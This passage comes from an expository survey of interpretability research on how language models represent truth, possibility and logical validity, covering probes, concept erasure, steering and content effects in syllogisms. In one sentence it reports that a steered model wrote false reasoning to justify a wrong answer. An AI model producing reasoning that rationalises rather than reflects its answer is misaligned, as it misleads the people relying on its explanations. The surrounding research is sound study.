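where δ is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The fraction is exactly 1 larger for the average true statement than for the average false one, so the formula subtracts one more δ from it, which closes the gap.

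To remove part-of-speech information from BERT, an early language model, *LEACE* took out 17 dimensions, while INLP took out 360 in 20 rounds and still left some of the information behind.

Ying and colleagues used this method to erase the difference between true and false for one type of truth at a time, then retrained the probes. With definitional truth erased, a probe could still learn to separate true from false empirical statements almost perfectly, but it no longer worked on definitional ones. The direction for definitional truth is therefore enough to read empirical truth, but not necessary. Whether probes still transferred to the remaining types depended on which type the researchers had erased. They estimated that groups of three to six domains accounted for most of the sharing of directions.

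Failure on the erased type is less informative because, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, the method guarantees it for linear probes trained on the data used to fit the eraser. They also show that information can survive within subgroups. After they erased information about chest tubes from representations of X-rays, probes could still detect the tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, if truth moved the hidden state one way in sentences with "not" and the opposite way in sentences without it, the averages for true and false sentences could match, and the eraser would have nothing to remove. A probe trained only on sentences with "not", or only on those without it, would still tell true from false.

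### When perpendicular directions agree

The usual way to compare two probes is by the cosine of the angle between them, but it can make similar probes look unrelated. In Ying and colleagues' data it was near zero for most pairs of domains, even though the definitional probe worked so well on empirical statements. They used a *Mahalanobis cosine* instead:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

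Here a and b are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The formula gives more weight to directions in which the hidden states vary a lot.

Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. One probe has the direction (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 1)/(√10 × √10), or 0.8. The two probes tend to agree because they differ only in the sign they give the second number, which varies much less than the first. For example, a statement with the hidden state (3, 1) scores 4 on the first probe and 2 on the second, and one with (−3, 1) scores −2 and −4.

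A straight line based on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores across pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The gap is large because the hidden states have 8,192 dimensions but most of their variation lies in fewer than 100.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the test data. If one probe is already almost perfect on those data, another probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well. Ying and colleagues found fits of at least 0.95 even in simulated data unrelated to language. The measure is therefore a better way to compare probes, but its success is not in itself a finding about how models represent truth.

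### Steering with truth directions

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and compared the probabilities it gave to the correct answer to a question and to a wrong answer of the same sort, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, or about 5% in the odds. The general direction lowered this relative log-probability by 0.07. Steering had almost no effect when the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so it mainly strengthened preferences that were already correct.

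These effects are small, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. All 1,024 questions were factual, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses any direction when it applies a definition.

### The dispute over a general truth direction

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argued that models have no general truth direction. They trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were right on seven sets of questions, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes for similar trivia sets transferred to each other, but most others did not. The ordinary cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5, and its correlation with transfer was only 0.59.

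Calling these directions nearly orthogonal overstates their difference. Random directions in such a large space have cosines very close to 0, so even 0.3 would be a clear resemblance. The ordinary cosine can also miss agreement between probes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines below 0.15 between directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions in two small models. Yet the direction for science questions improved answers on related school subjects by 6 to 20 percentage points over the models' ordinary scoring.

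Azizian and colleagues' poor transfer scores and their mixed-training experiment don't depend on the cosine, though. Probes trained on six sets of questions did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that set. Including the seventh set in training brought performance close to that of specialised probes, but adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well. If correctness in trivia raised only the first number in a hidden state and correctness in mathematics raised only the second, the direction (1, 1) would work for both, although the two signals would have nothing in common.

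Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the probe they trained on all domains may be such a sum. But this cannot explain the transfer from definitional to empirical truth, because the probe that transferred was trained without any empirical statements. The two studies also measured different things. A model may have one signal for whether a statement it is given is true and many for whether it has just answered a question correctly.

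Poulis and colleagues found that a difference in difficulty can look like a difference in the type of truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, truth became readable early for simple facts about cities and much later for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". It also became readable late for statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany, which are empirical but require counting. The delay for sums therefore does not by itself show that the model treats mathematical truths differently from facts about the world.

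Poulis and colleagues also found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the probe's direction almost perpendicular, by the ordinary cosine, to the one they found without the question. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from an angle between definitions and facts.

### How a truth signal can arise in training

Training data doesn't label statements as true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer to show how a model could still learn to distinguish them. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that detects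 a false statement can therefore better predict the text that follows.

Each of their training examples has two subjects and two answers, as in "capital of France, Paris, capital of Italy, Rome". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that infers which kind of example it is reading saves, when there are many possible answers,

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

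bits in predicting the second answer. This is 1 bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues traced how the signal arises in a simplified version of the network. This version learns to map "capital of France" to −France + Paris, and "Paris" to France − Paris. If the two appear together, the terms cancel and the total is zero. If "Rome" follows "capital of France", the total is −France + Paris + Italy − Rome, and these four terms give a vector of length √4, or 2.

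The network then rescales every hidden state to the same length, as transformers normally do. Suppose the hidden state also contains a part of length 1 that predicts the next answer. After a true statement, this part keeps its full length. After a false one, the total length is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so rescaling shrinks this part to 45% of its original length. This makes the network less confident in the answer it has memorised, which is useful because the next answer will probably be random too. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones, which it could not do before.

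Ravfogel and colleagues' network learned the facts long before it separated true from false. When they trained all its parts on 512 subjects with 99% true examples, it memorised the answers within about 1,000 batches. A linear probe could distinguish true from false statements only after about 7,500 batches, when the network also began to lower its confidence after false statements. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. In Llama 3 8B, a correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that the large model uses it.

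In the one-layer model, a statement counts as true if its answer is the one most often paired with its subject in training. The mechanism would work the same way for definitions and facts, which would help explain why one probe can detect truth in both. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each network on a single relation, such as where a person works, and left open whether "has three sides" and "is the capital of" would share one truth direction.

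## What meaning rules out and what is only unlikely

A system that knew only frequencies should have trouble telling impossible events from rare ones. People seldom write about chilling drinks with snow and almost never about chilling them with fire, so both descriptions would have similar counts, near zero. Anyone who knows what fire is can easily tell that only the second is impossible. Researchers have therefore used very unlikely events to test whether language models have learned more than how often things happen. They first measured the probabilities that models give to sentences, and later examined hidden states.

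### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 beginnings such as "chilling a drink using" and gave each one four endings. Each ending puts the event in a different *modal category*:

| Ending | Modal category | Status of the event |
|---|---|---|
| ice | Probable | Possible and commonplace |
| snow | Improbable | Possible but unusual |
| fire | Impossible | Breaks a law of nature |
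| yesterday | Inconceivable | Makes no literal sense, whatever the laws of nature |

A *selectional restriction* is a requirement that a verb places on the words that go with it. Some verbs need a physical object, and others need something *animate*, such as a person or an animal. The phrase "chill a drink with yesterday" breaks a selectional restriction, because a day isn't something anyone can use to chill a drink, whatever the laws of physics. "Chill a drink with fire" only conflicts with physics, and readers would follow a story set in a world where fire cools drinks. Similarly, a hamster can't lift a refrigerator because it is too weak, but nothing can entertain a refrigerator, because "entertain" needs an animate object.

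This makes the inconceivable category the closest of the four to breaking a definition. People disbelieve a claim that fire chilled the drink, but they fail to understand a claim that yesterday chilled it, which is the reaction Grice and Strawson described to the three-year-old adult. Being inconceivable still differs from breaking a definition, since "The bachelor kissed his wife" contradicts the definition of "bachelor" but satisfies every requirement of "kiss".

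The line between impossible and inconceivable is also less clear than the example suggests. Hu, Sosa and Ullman counted "washing your hair with a rainbow" as impossible, but noted that it might instead break a requirement that people wash with liquids. If "mail" requires something mailable and "inflate" something inflatable, there may be as many restrictions as there are verbs. Quine's doubt about definitions would then apply to individual verbs, because each restriction would be hard to tell from ordinary knowledge about mailing or inflating.

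### How people sort the events

People can nevertheless sort such events fairly well. Hu, Sosa and Ullman asked 149 participants to label each event as probable, improbable, impossible or nonsense. Participants agreed with the researchers' labels for 96% of the probable events, 55% of the improbable, 63% of the impossible and 83% of the inconceivable ones. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. For example, participants called 24% of the impossible events nonsense.

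Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable, and the last two did not differ significantly. So people don't seem to tell inconceivable events from impossible ones by judging which are less likely. But the scale may hide a difference, because someone who thought the "yesterday" event was a thousand times less likely than the "fire" event would still have to put both at the bottom.

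The distinction could be one of kind. A program that calculates square roots will return a number for 45 but reject the word "dog" before it calculates anything, and the mind might reject "yesterday" in a similar way. Or the distinction could be one of degree, with improbable events having a probability of one in a hundred, impossible ones one in a million and inconceivable ones one in a trillion. Studies of readers' brain activity have supported both views. Some found that readers respond differently to broken selectional restrictions than to sentences that conflict with knowledge of the world, and others found much the same response to both. Hu, Sosa and Ullman think their data best fit the view that people treat the difference as one of kind, even though the statistics of language may be enough to distinguish the categories.

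### Sentence probabilities in the expected order

To see whether those statistics are enough, they measured the surprisal of each ending in five models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to Llama 3 70B. In every model, average surprisal per token rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable. It was highest for ungrammatical endings added for comparison, such as "chilling a drink using onto".

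In Llama 3 70B, surprisal rose by 1.16 points from probable to improbable endings, 1.40 from improbable to impossible, and 1.30 from impossible to inconceivable, after controlling for how common each ending is in a large collection of text. Frequency can't explain the last increase, because the inconceivable endings were more common phrases than the others, which should have made them less surprising.

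Hu, Sosa and Ullman also tried a program that only counts. It finds the longest run of preceding words that also appears in 2.6 trillion tokens of text, then counts what came next there. Its surprisal rose by only 0.38, 0.10 and 0.39 points over the same three steps. None of the increases was statistically significant, although the first and third were close to the threshold.

The neural models therefore do more than look up word sequences, but this doesn't require any knowledge of physics. A model that was never trained on the phrase "chilling a drink using yesterday" may have learned that such phrases usually end in words like "ice" or "water", and that "yesterday" resembles neither. The frequencies of kinds of words can therefore distinguish events even when the frequencies of the exact phrases don't.

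An earlier study, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022), found that models were good at ruling out the impossible but weaker at ranking what is possible. It compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" with versions that swap the two nouns. The five models tested, from BERT to the 30-billion-weight MPT, gave the possible version a higher score in 93–98% of such pairs. For sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy", where the swapped version is unlikely but breaks no restriction, they scored the likelier version higher in only 74–84% of pairs.

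People scored 100% and 95% on the same two sets. The 100% is partly a result of screening, because Kauf and colleagues excluded participants who did not rate the possible sentences in the first set at least one point higher than the impossible ones. The first set pairs a person with a thing, such as a laptop, and the second pairs two people, but this difference doesn't fully explain why the models scored lower on the second. On pairs such as an actor winning an award or a battle, which also involve a person and a thing, the models scored 86–93%, still below their results for teachers and laptops.

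Kauf and colleagues suggest that *reporting bias* contributes. People leave out the obvious, so text overrepresents unlikely events relative to likely ones, but it rarely describes impossible events. If so, a model can learn which events are impossible more easily than how likely the possible ones are.

### The brake and the explorer

The pattern in the averages does not hold when the impossible word suits the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used sentences in which a car is given a parking ticket by "the explorer" or "the brake". An explorer could conceivably hand out a parking ticket and a brake could not, but brakes have more to do with cars. The English items came from an experiment on human readers by Mariana Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, and there were 154 pairs for each comparison.

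Another item begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". Its five endings differ in possibility, typicality and relatedness to the topic. For each comparison, the table gives the share of pairs in which the possible sentence received the higher probability, with endings from this item as examples.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% | 100% |
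| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 98.1% | 93.5% |
| patient (atypical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95.5% | 97.4% |
| patient (atypical, related) | medication (related) | 76.1% | 72.9% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 79.4% | 74.8% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 31.0% | 16.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. Michaelov and colleagues list English scores for 40 models, all of which fell below 50% on the comparison in the bottom row, ranging from 16.8% to 42.6%. The Mandarin scores, based on 57 pairs, ranged from 22.4% to 50%.

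The researchers tested ten sizes of a model called Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Larger models did better on the easier comparisons but not on the hardest one, where the smallest fully trained model scored 29.7% and the largest 29.0%. All the models were base models, not yet trained as chatbots, so the scores don't show how a chatbot would answer if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

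These results seem incompatible with those of Hu, Sosa and Ullman, although both studies tested Llama 3 8B. The categories don't explain the conflict. Michaelov and colleagues call their sentences impossible, but Hu, Sosa and Ullman would call a sentence about a brake handing out tickets inconceivable, because it breaks a selectional restriction. Based on their averages, models should have easily distinguished it from a merely improbable sentence.

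Both results can hold because a word's probability reflects several things. Suppose that breaking a selectional restriction adds 3 bits to a word's surprisal and that being related to the topic subtracts 4. If neither word in a pair is related to the topic, the one that breaks the restriction is 3 bits more surprising, and the model correctly gives the other a higher probability. But if only the word that breaks the restriction is related to the topic, it is 1 bit less surprising than the other word, which makes it twice as probable. "Yesterday" has no special connection with cold drinks, so nothing offsets its penalty, whereas Michaelov and colleagues chose pairs in which the word that breaks the restriction is related to the topic.

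Their statistical analysis supports this. Relatedness, typicality and the frequency of the two words each affected whether a model got a pair right, though the researchers flagged frequency as a possible confound. Kauf and colleagues had found a similar mixture. The scores of a sentence and its swapped version had correlations between 0.57 and 0.95, so the scores depended heavily on which words a sentence contained, regardless of their order.

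A sentence's surprisal doesn't show what is wrong with it, either. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested eight models and found that sentences with odd meanings consistently had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had found the opposite with their own test sentences.

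### Directions for possibility

A model's hidden states might still represent what is possible, even if other influences outweigh that information in its output probabilities. Kauf and colleagues found some sign of this using probes that could separate plausible from implausible sentences. A probe trained on possible and impossible events was almost perfect on new sentences of the same type but failed on likely and unlikely ones, so they concluded that selectional restrictions have a distinct signature. But probes trained on likely and unlikely events did about as well on impossible ones. The hidden states may contain a general signal of plausibility and a stronger one for broken restrictions, which the first probe would have relied on.

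Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for a direction that separates each pair of modal categories. They used the sentences from *Shades of Zero*, so each comparison involved the same beginning with two different endings. They averaged each category's hidden states at the final full stop and subtracted one average from the other. For example, they subtracted the average for impossible events, such as baking a cake "inside a freezer", from the average for probable ones. They called the result a *modal difference vector*. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's hidden state lay further along the vector. They chose the layer by testing each one on held-out sentences.

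They then tested the same vectors on three other sets of sentences: one from Brandon Goulding and colleagues, which included biological impossibilities such as being born with two wings; one from Vega-Mendoza and colleagues, the source of the brake and explorer examples; and the set with the teacher and the laptop. These tests are demanding because the inconceivable sentences used to build the vectors all put an abstract noun where a physical object belongs, as in baking a cake "inside a sigh". The inconceivable sentences about brakes and laptops contain only physical things and mix up which of them are animate.

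In the five models with at least 2 billion weights, the hidden-state vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories in the new sets, sometimes by a wide margin. They worked when the two sentences had the same words in a different order. They also separated improbable from inconceivable sentences when the inconceivable word was related to the topic, a case where every model's probabilities were systematically wrong.

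Lepori and colleagues compared the modal difference vectors with random directions and with the directions along which hidden states for ordinary text vary most. Only the modal difference vectors handled both the misleadingly related words and the reordered sentences. The directions of greatest variation did about as well on the misleadingly related words, but not on the reordered sentences.

The six models with fewer than 2 billion weights gave mixed results. Their probabilities distinguished probable from inconceivable sentences better than their vectors did. Lepori and colleagues infer that no single direction in these models covers both missing animacy and missing concreteness. A small model may represent a laptop that buys a teacher and a sigh that holds a cake as two unrelated faults, with no general representation of a broken selectional restriction.

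The threshold is uncertain because four of the six small models were versions of GPT-2, released in 2019, while all five larger models date from 2024. Better training data could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

Work on grammar gives another reason to doubt that models have one general signal for broken rules. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) searched six models for internal features specific to grammatical violations. It tested whether switching a feature off affected ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones. Across thirteen grammatical phenomena, very few candidates met all the criteria, and no feature was shared by every category of violation. The study did not cover sentences that are odd in meaning.

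### The order in which the distinctions appear

Lepori and colleagues found that the distinctions emerge in the same order as models get larger, as training proceeds and from earlier to later layers. Directions that separate inconceivable events from the rest emerge first, followed by those that separate probable from impossible events, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Hu, Sosa and Ullman had also found, from surprisal during the training of the OLMo model, that the distinction between improbable and impossible events emerges last. Young children have trouble with the same distinction and tend to say that very unusual events cannot happen.

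The order fits the idea that a model learns what word meanings rule out before it learns what is physically impossible. But the inconceivable items are also easier to spot, since a model only has to detect an abstract noun after "inside" or "using", while telling snow from fire requires it to represent what each does to a drink.

### Where people disagree

The tests so far had used labels assigned by researchers, but participants in Hu, Sosa and Ullman's study often disagreed with the labels for the two middle categories, improbable and impossible. Lepori and colleagues therefore also tried to predict how people's answers would divide. They placed each event along three of their vectors (probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable) and fitted a simple statistical model to the three positions.

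The predictions were closer to people's answers than those based on sentence probability, random directions or the general directions. The table shows the share of participants who thought it possible for someone to stay awake for a given time, with predictions from Gemma 2 9B:

| Staying awake for | People | From the vectors | From sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
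| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The vectors capture the doubt about five days and much of the fall from hours to years, while sentence probability hardly changes. This is good evidence that the hidden states hold graded information about what people consider possible. It doesn't show that the model uses the three directions to reach a judgement, because the researchers fitted the final step to human answers.

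### Steering towards nonsense

To test whether models use these distinctions, Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B while the models completed 30 sentence beginnings. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Steering towards "improbable" produced "pizza" among other endings, steering towards "impossible" produced "video game" and "snake", and steering towards "inconceivable" produced "smile". The unsteered version of each model assigned progressively lower probability to the continuations from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

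The researchers call this evidence preliminary. Some steering attempts failed, such as when they steered Llama towards "inconceivable" and it still completed "Someone hit the ball with a" with "hammer", "bat" and "club". Other outputs contained fragments of web-page code. Rising surprisal would also be expected if steering simply disrupted the model to different degrees, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

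### Laws of nature against meanings

The vector that separates impossible from inconceivable events is the most relevant of these to the difference between definitions and regularities, but it has the least support. None of the three new sets contained both categories, so Lepori and colleagues could test this vector only on sentences from the set that had produced it. In that set, inconceivable endings are abstract and impossible ones are mostly physical, so the vector may only separate abstract words like "sigh" from physical ones like "freezer".

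Lepori and colleagues placed 2,000 varied sentences along the vector and compared their positions with people's ratings. The positions were most closely related to how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it brings to mind physical objects or places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may recognise the inconceivable by failing to imagine it. However, a direction separating concrete from abstract nouns would produce much the same correlations, so the results do not rule out that the vector represents this distinction instead.

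A fairer test would use only physical nouns, as in the hamster lifting or entertaining a refrigerator. It would also include sentences that contradict a definition without violating any selectional restriction. Kauf and colleagues suggest one for future work: "She gave birth to her mother." Both people are animate, so the sentence meets the verb's requirements.

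## Whether a conclusion follows and whether it is believable

Logic offers a stricter test of whether a model can set aside what it has learned about the world. An argument is *valid* if its form guarantees a true conclusion whenever the premises are true, whatever the words stand for. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, although the conclusion is absurd. "No canines are cats, and no dogs are cats, so some dogs are canines" is invalid, although the conclusion is true. Both are *syllogisms*, arguments with two premises and three terms.

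Psychologists have known since at least the 1980s that people often accept an invalid syllogism because they believe its conclusion. This influence of believability on judgements of validity is called the *content effect*, and language models show it too.

### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights on syllogisms like these. Their 1,280 items covered all 64 combinations of premises in traditional logic, and half had *plausible* conclusions, which here just means conclusions that are true in the real world. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer "valid" or "invalid" immediately, its accuracy was:

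| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.92% |
| Invalid argument | 67.50% | 98.04% |

The content effect is the average advantage a model gets when plausibility points to the right answer:

CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))]

where A is accuracy. For Qwen2.5-32B this is ½ [(100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)], or 34.81 percentage points, which the paper writes as 0.348. A model that judged validity purely by plausibility would score 1. A score of 0 doesn't establish good logic, though, because a model that called every argument invalid would also score 0.

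The effect fell sharply when the models reasoned in writing before answering. It dropped from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B (the paper's appendix gives 0.017). It fell in every model but one of the ten, Qwen3-32B, which stayed at about 0.06, already the lowest score without written reasoning.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. Bertolazzi and colleagues reported an effect of 0.418 for Qwen2.5-7B. Valentino, Kim and colleagues found an effect of only about 5 percentage points in the same model, using different syllogisms and their own measure (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, 2025).

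### Two directions that overlap

To find out why plausibility affects judgements of validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for a direction in the model's hidden states for each. They computed a validity vector by taking the average hidden state just before the answer for arguments the model labelled valid and subtracting the average for those it labelled invalid. They computed a plausibility vector in the same way from a second task, in which the model classified single statements as true or false.

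Adding or subtracting a vector at a late layer reversed nearly all the model's answers on the matching task, but doing so at early layers had almost no effect. The two vectors were also similar, with an average cosine between 0.53 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, although one passage in the paper gives 0.48 as the lower end. For comparison, the researchers built vectors for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another. Their cosines with the validity vector were only about 0.10 to 0.17 in absolute value.

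Each vector also changed the other judgement. Adding the plausibility vector could turn "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity vector could turn "false" into "true". Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where each vector reversed more than 75% of answers on the other task. In Qwen3-4B the figure was about 50%. The paper doesn't report how many answers the two comparison vectors would have reversed.

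Models with more similar vectors tended to have larger content effects. In a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect (p = 0.017). Answering immediately instead of reasoning in writing was associated with an increase of 0.19, so similarity explains only part of the bias.

Some of the overlap may come from the method, because the researchers grouped arguments by the model's answers, which were biased. Based on the published accuracies, about 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, against 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting the two groups' averages would put some plausibility into the validity vector even if the underlying directions were unrelated. But this can't be the main explanation, because the vectors were about as similar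 after written reasoning, when the answers hardly depended on plausibility.

A more serious alternative is that both vectors partly represent agreement. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose 175 value statements, such as that abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. Steering along this direction also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. When the model judged claims such as "'a' comes before 'b'", the claims' positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.995 with their positions along a separately derived truth direction.

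The vectors for "valid" and "true" could overlap because both words express agreement, even if the model has no particular tendency to confuse logic with fact. The comparison vectors don't rule this out, since calling a request harmless is not agreeing with a claim. Grammaticality would be a better comparison, because calling a sentence grammatical also expresses approval but has nothing to do with truth or validity.

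### How readable signals can interfere

Valentino and colleagues used probes to decode both validity and plausibility from hidden states, most clearly about three-quarters of the way through the layers. So a model can have information about both while one still distorts its judgement of the other.

A hidden state with just two numbers shows how. Let v be the strength of the validity signal and p the strength of the plausibility signal, with negative values for "invalid" and "implausible". Suppose the hidden state is

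(v + 0.6p, 0.8p)

The two directions then have a cosine of 0.6. If an argument looks mildly invalid (v = −0.5) but has a plausible conclusion (p = 1), its hidden state is (0.1, 0.8). A model that answers "valid" whenever the first number is positive wrongly accepts this argument, but a probe can subtract 0.75 times the second number from the first and recover the exact validity signal, −0.5. In the terms used earlier, validity and plausibility are both decodable, but they don't change independently.

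Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, found similar interference between components of GPT-2 Medium. Given "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the early layers favour the answer B, which would repeat the first premise. Attention components then detect that B occurs twice, one of them suppresses it, and others carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the answer. When real words replaced the letters, the model still needed these components, but other attention components that carry world knowledge also affected the answer.

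A probe may recover the correct answer even when the model's output is no better than guessing. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used 80 causal questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as evidence from a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models, probes recovered the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time. Ding and Zhang say that the answers revert to common sense, but this can't be the only influence, because accuracy would then be near 0. The probe scores also call for some caution, because probes trained on shuffled labels, which should score close to 50%, still scored roughly 60–70% by the paper's figures.

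### Reducing the bias without retraining

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from plausibility by steering. They averaged the hidden states for all the validity questions and subtracted the average for all the plausibility questions:

d = μ(validity task) − μ(plausibility task)

They then added 1.5 times this vector while the model judged validity without written reasoning.

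| Model | Content effect before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 0.072 | 81.62% | 82.21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 0.043 | 86.54% | 96.70% |

Qwen2.5-32B became much less biased but hardly any better at logic. Its errors were spread more evenly between arguments where plausibility helped and arguments where it misled. The improvement in Qwen3-14B is more impressive, but its 96.70% accuracy is identical to the figure in the paper's main table for the same model with written reasoning. The appendix gives 98.47% for written reasoning, so one of these figures may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the strength and layer that worked best, so both results are best cases.

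They take this vector's success as further evidence that overlapping representations cause the bias. But the vector reflects every average difference between the two tasks, including that one uses three-line arguments and the other single sentences. It may work by strengthening the signal that the question is about validity, without separating the two judgements.

A more elaborate method almost eliminates the bias. Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, paired syllogisms about real things with abstract versions such as "All X need Y". They trained small networks to take a model's hidden state for the worded version and predict a suitable hidden state from the abstract ones, then blended the prediction into the model's computation. They scored the results with

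bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − gap)

where the gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where plausibility agrees with validity and arguments where it conflicts. Across six models, the average rose from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100.

It is less clear that the method works by removing content. If that were all it did, models should do about as well on worded syllogisms as on abstract ones, but the steered models' accuracy on worded syllogisms was 4–17% higher than their accuracy on abstract ones. The added networks were trained on examples labelled valid or invalid, and the dataset has only 24 logical forms, so the networks may have learned which forms are valid and supplied the answer themselves. Steering also lowered scores on general-knowledge questions more than on reasoning questions.

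Engineers can avoid the problem by moving the logic outside the network, much as KRYPTON's designers kept definitions in a separate store. SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, set a 2026 task on judging whether syllogisms in 12 languages are valid, regardless of their content. One entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), combined language models with formal verification. Whether a conclusion is believable doesn't affect a formal checker's result, but a language model can still make mistakes when it translates the argument into logic.

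### Why written reasoning helps

Written reasoning left the overlap between the vectors almost unchanged, and steering reversed answers as effectively as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open why the bias nearly disappeared anyway, but their plots suggest an explanation. When a model answered immediately, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small effect of plausibility could change the answer. After written reasoning, the "valid" and "invalid" groups were tighter and further apart.

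In the two-number example, suppose reasoning strengthens the signal for the invalid argument from −0.5 to −2. The argument's plausible conclusion still adds 0.6 to the first number, but the total is now −1.4, so the model correctly answers "invalid". The angle between the two directions hasn't changed.

Steering can still reverse the answer because the steering vectors are much larger than plausibility's normal effect. Each vector is the full difference between the average positive case and the average negative case, so it grows as the two groups move apart. Reversing nearly every answer therefore shows that a direction can control a judgement, but not how much plausibility normally affects it.

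A second possibility is that the final answer mostly depends on what the model has just written. If the text already says that the conclusion doesn't follow, the model has less need to judge the argument again. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias, cites evidence that written reasoning shifts models from relying on associations learned in training towards reasoning from the text in their context. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the hidden state just before the answer, so they could not tell whether plausibility influenced the written reasoning.

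When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards a wrong answer, its written reasoning often changed to support that answer. For instance, to support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h".

Written reasoning also helped less in Maraia and colleagues' tests, where it raised the average bias-penalised accuracy from 58.1 to 72.0. This is partly because they included Mistral-7B, which barely improved (30.2 to 34.3). The two studies roughly agree on Qwen2.5-7B with written reasoning. Maraia and colleagues report a score of 81.7, and Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures give about 78. For Qwen3-14B, Maraia and colleagues' score is 83.1 and Bertolazzi and colleagues' is about 96. Qwen3-14B can produce long reasoning before it answers, so the gap may come from differences in how the two groups prompted it.

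Longer reasoning does not reduce every bias. *DERELAB* (2026) found that most models were slow to revise conclusions when new evidence contradicted them, and that extended reasoning suppressed this tendency in Qwen3-32B. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on six other biases, including the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, and found no reliable reduction as reasoning got longer. Unlike syllogisms, many everyday estimates have no rule that a model can apply step by step.

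### When ignoring content is the mistake

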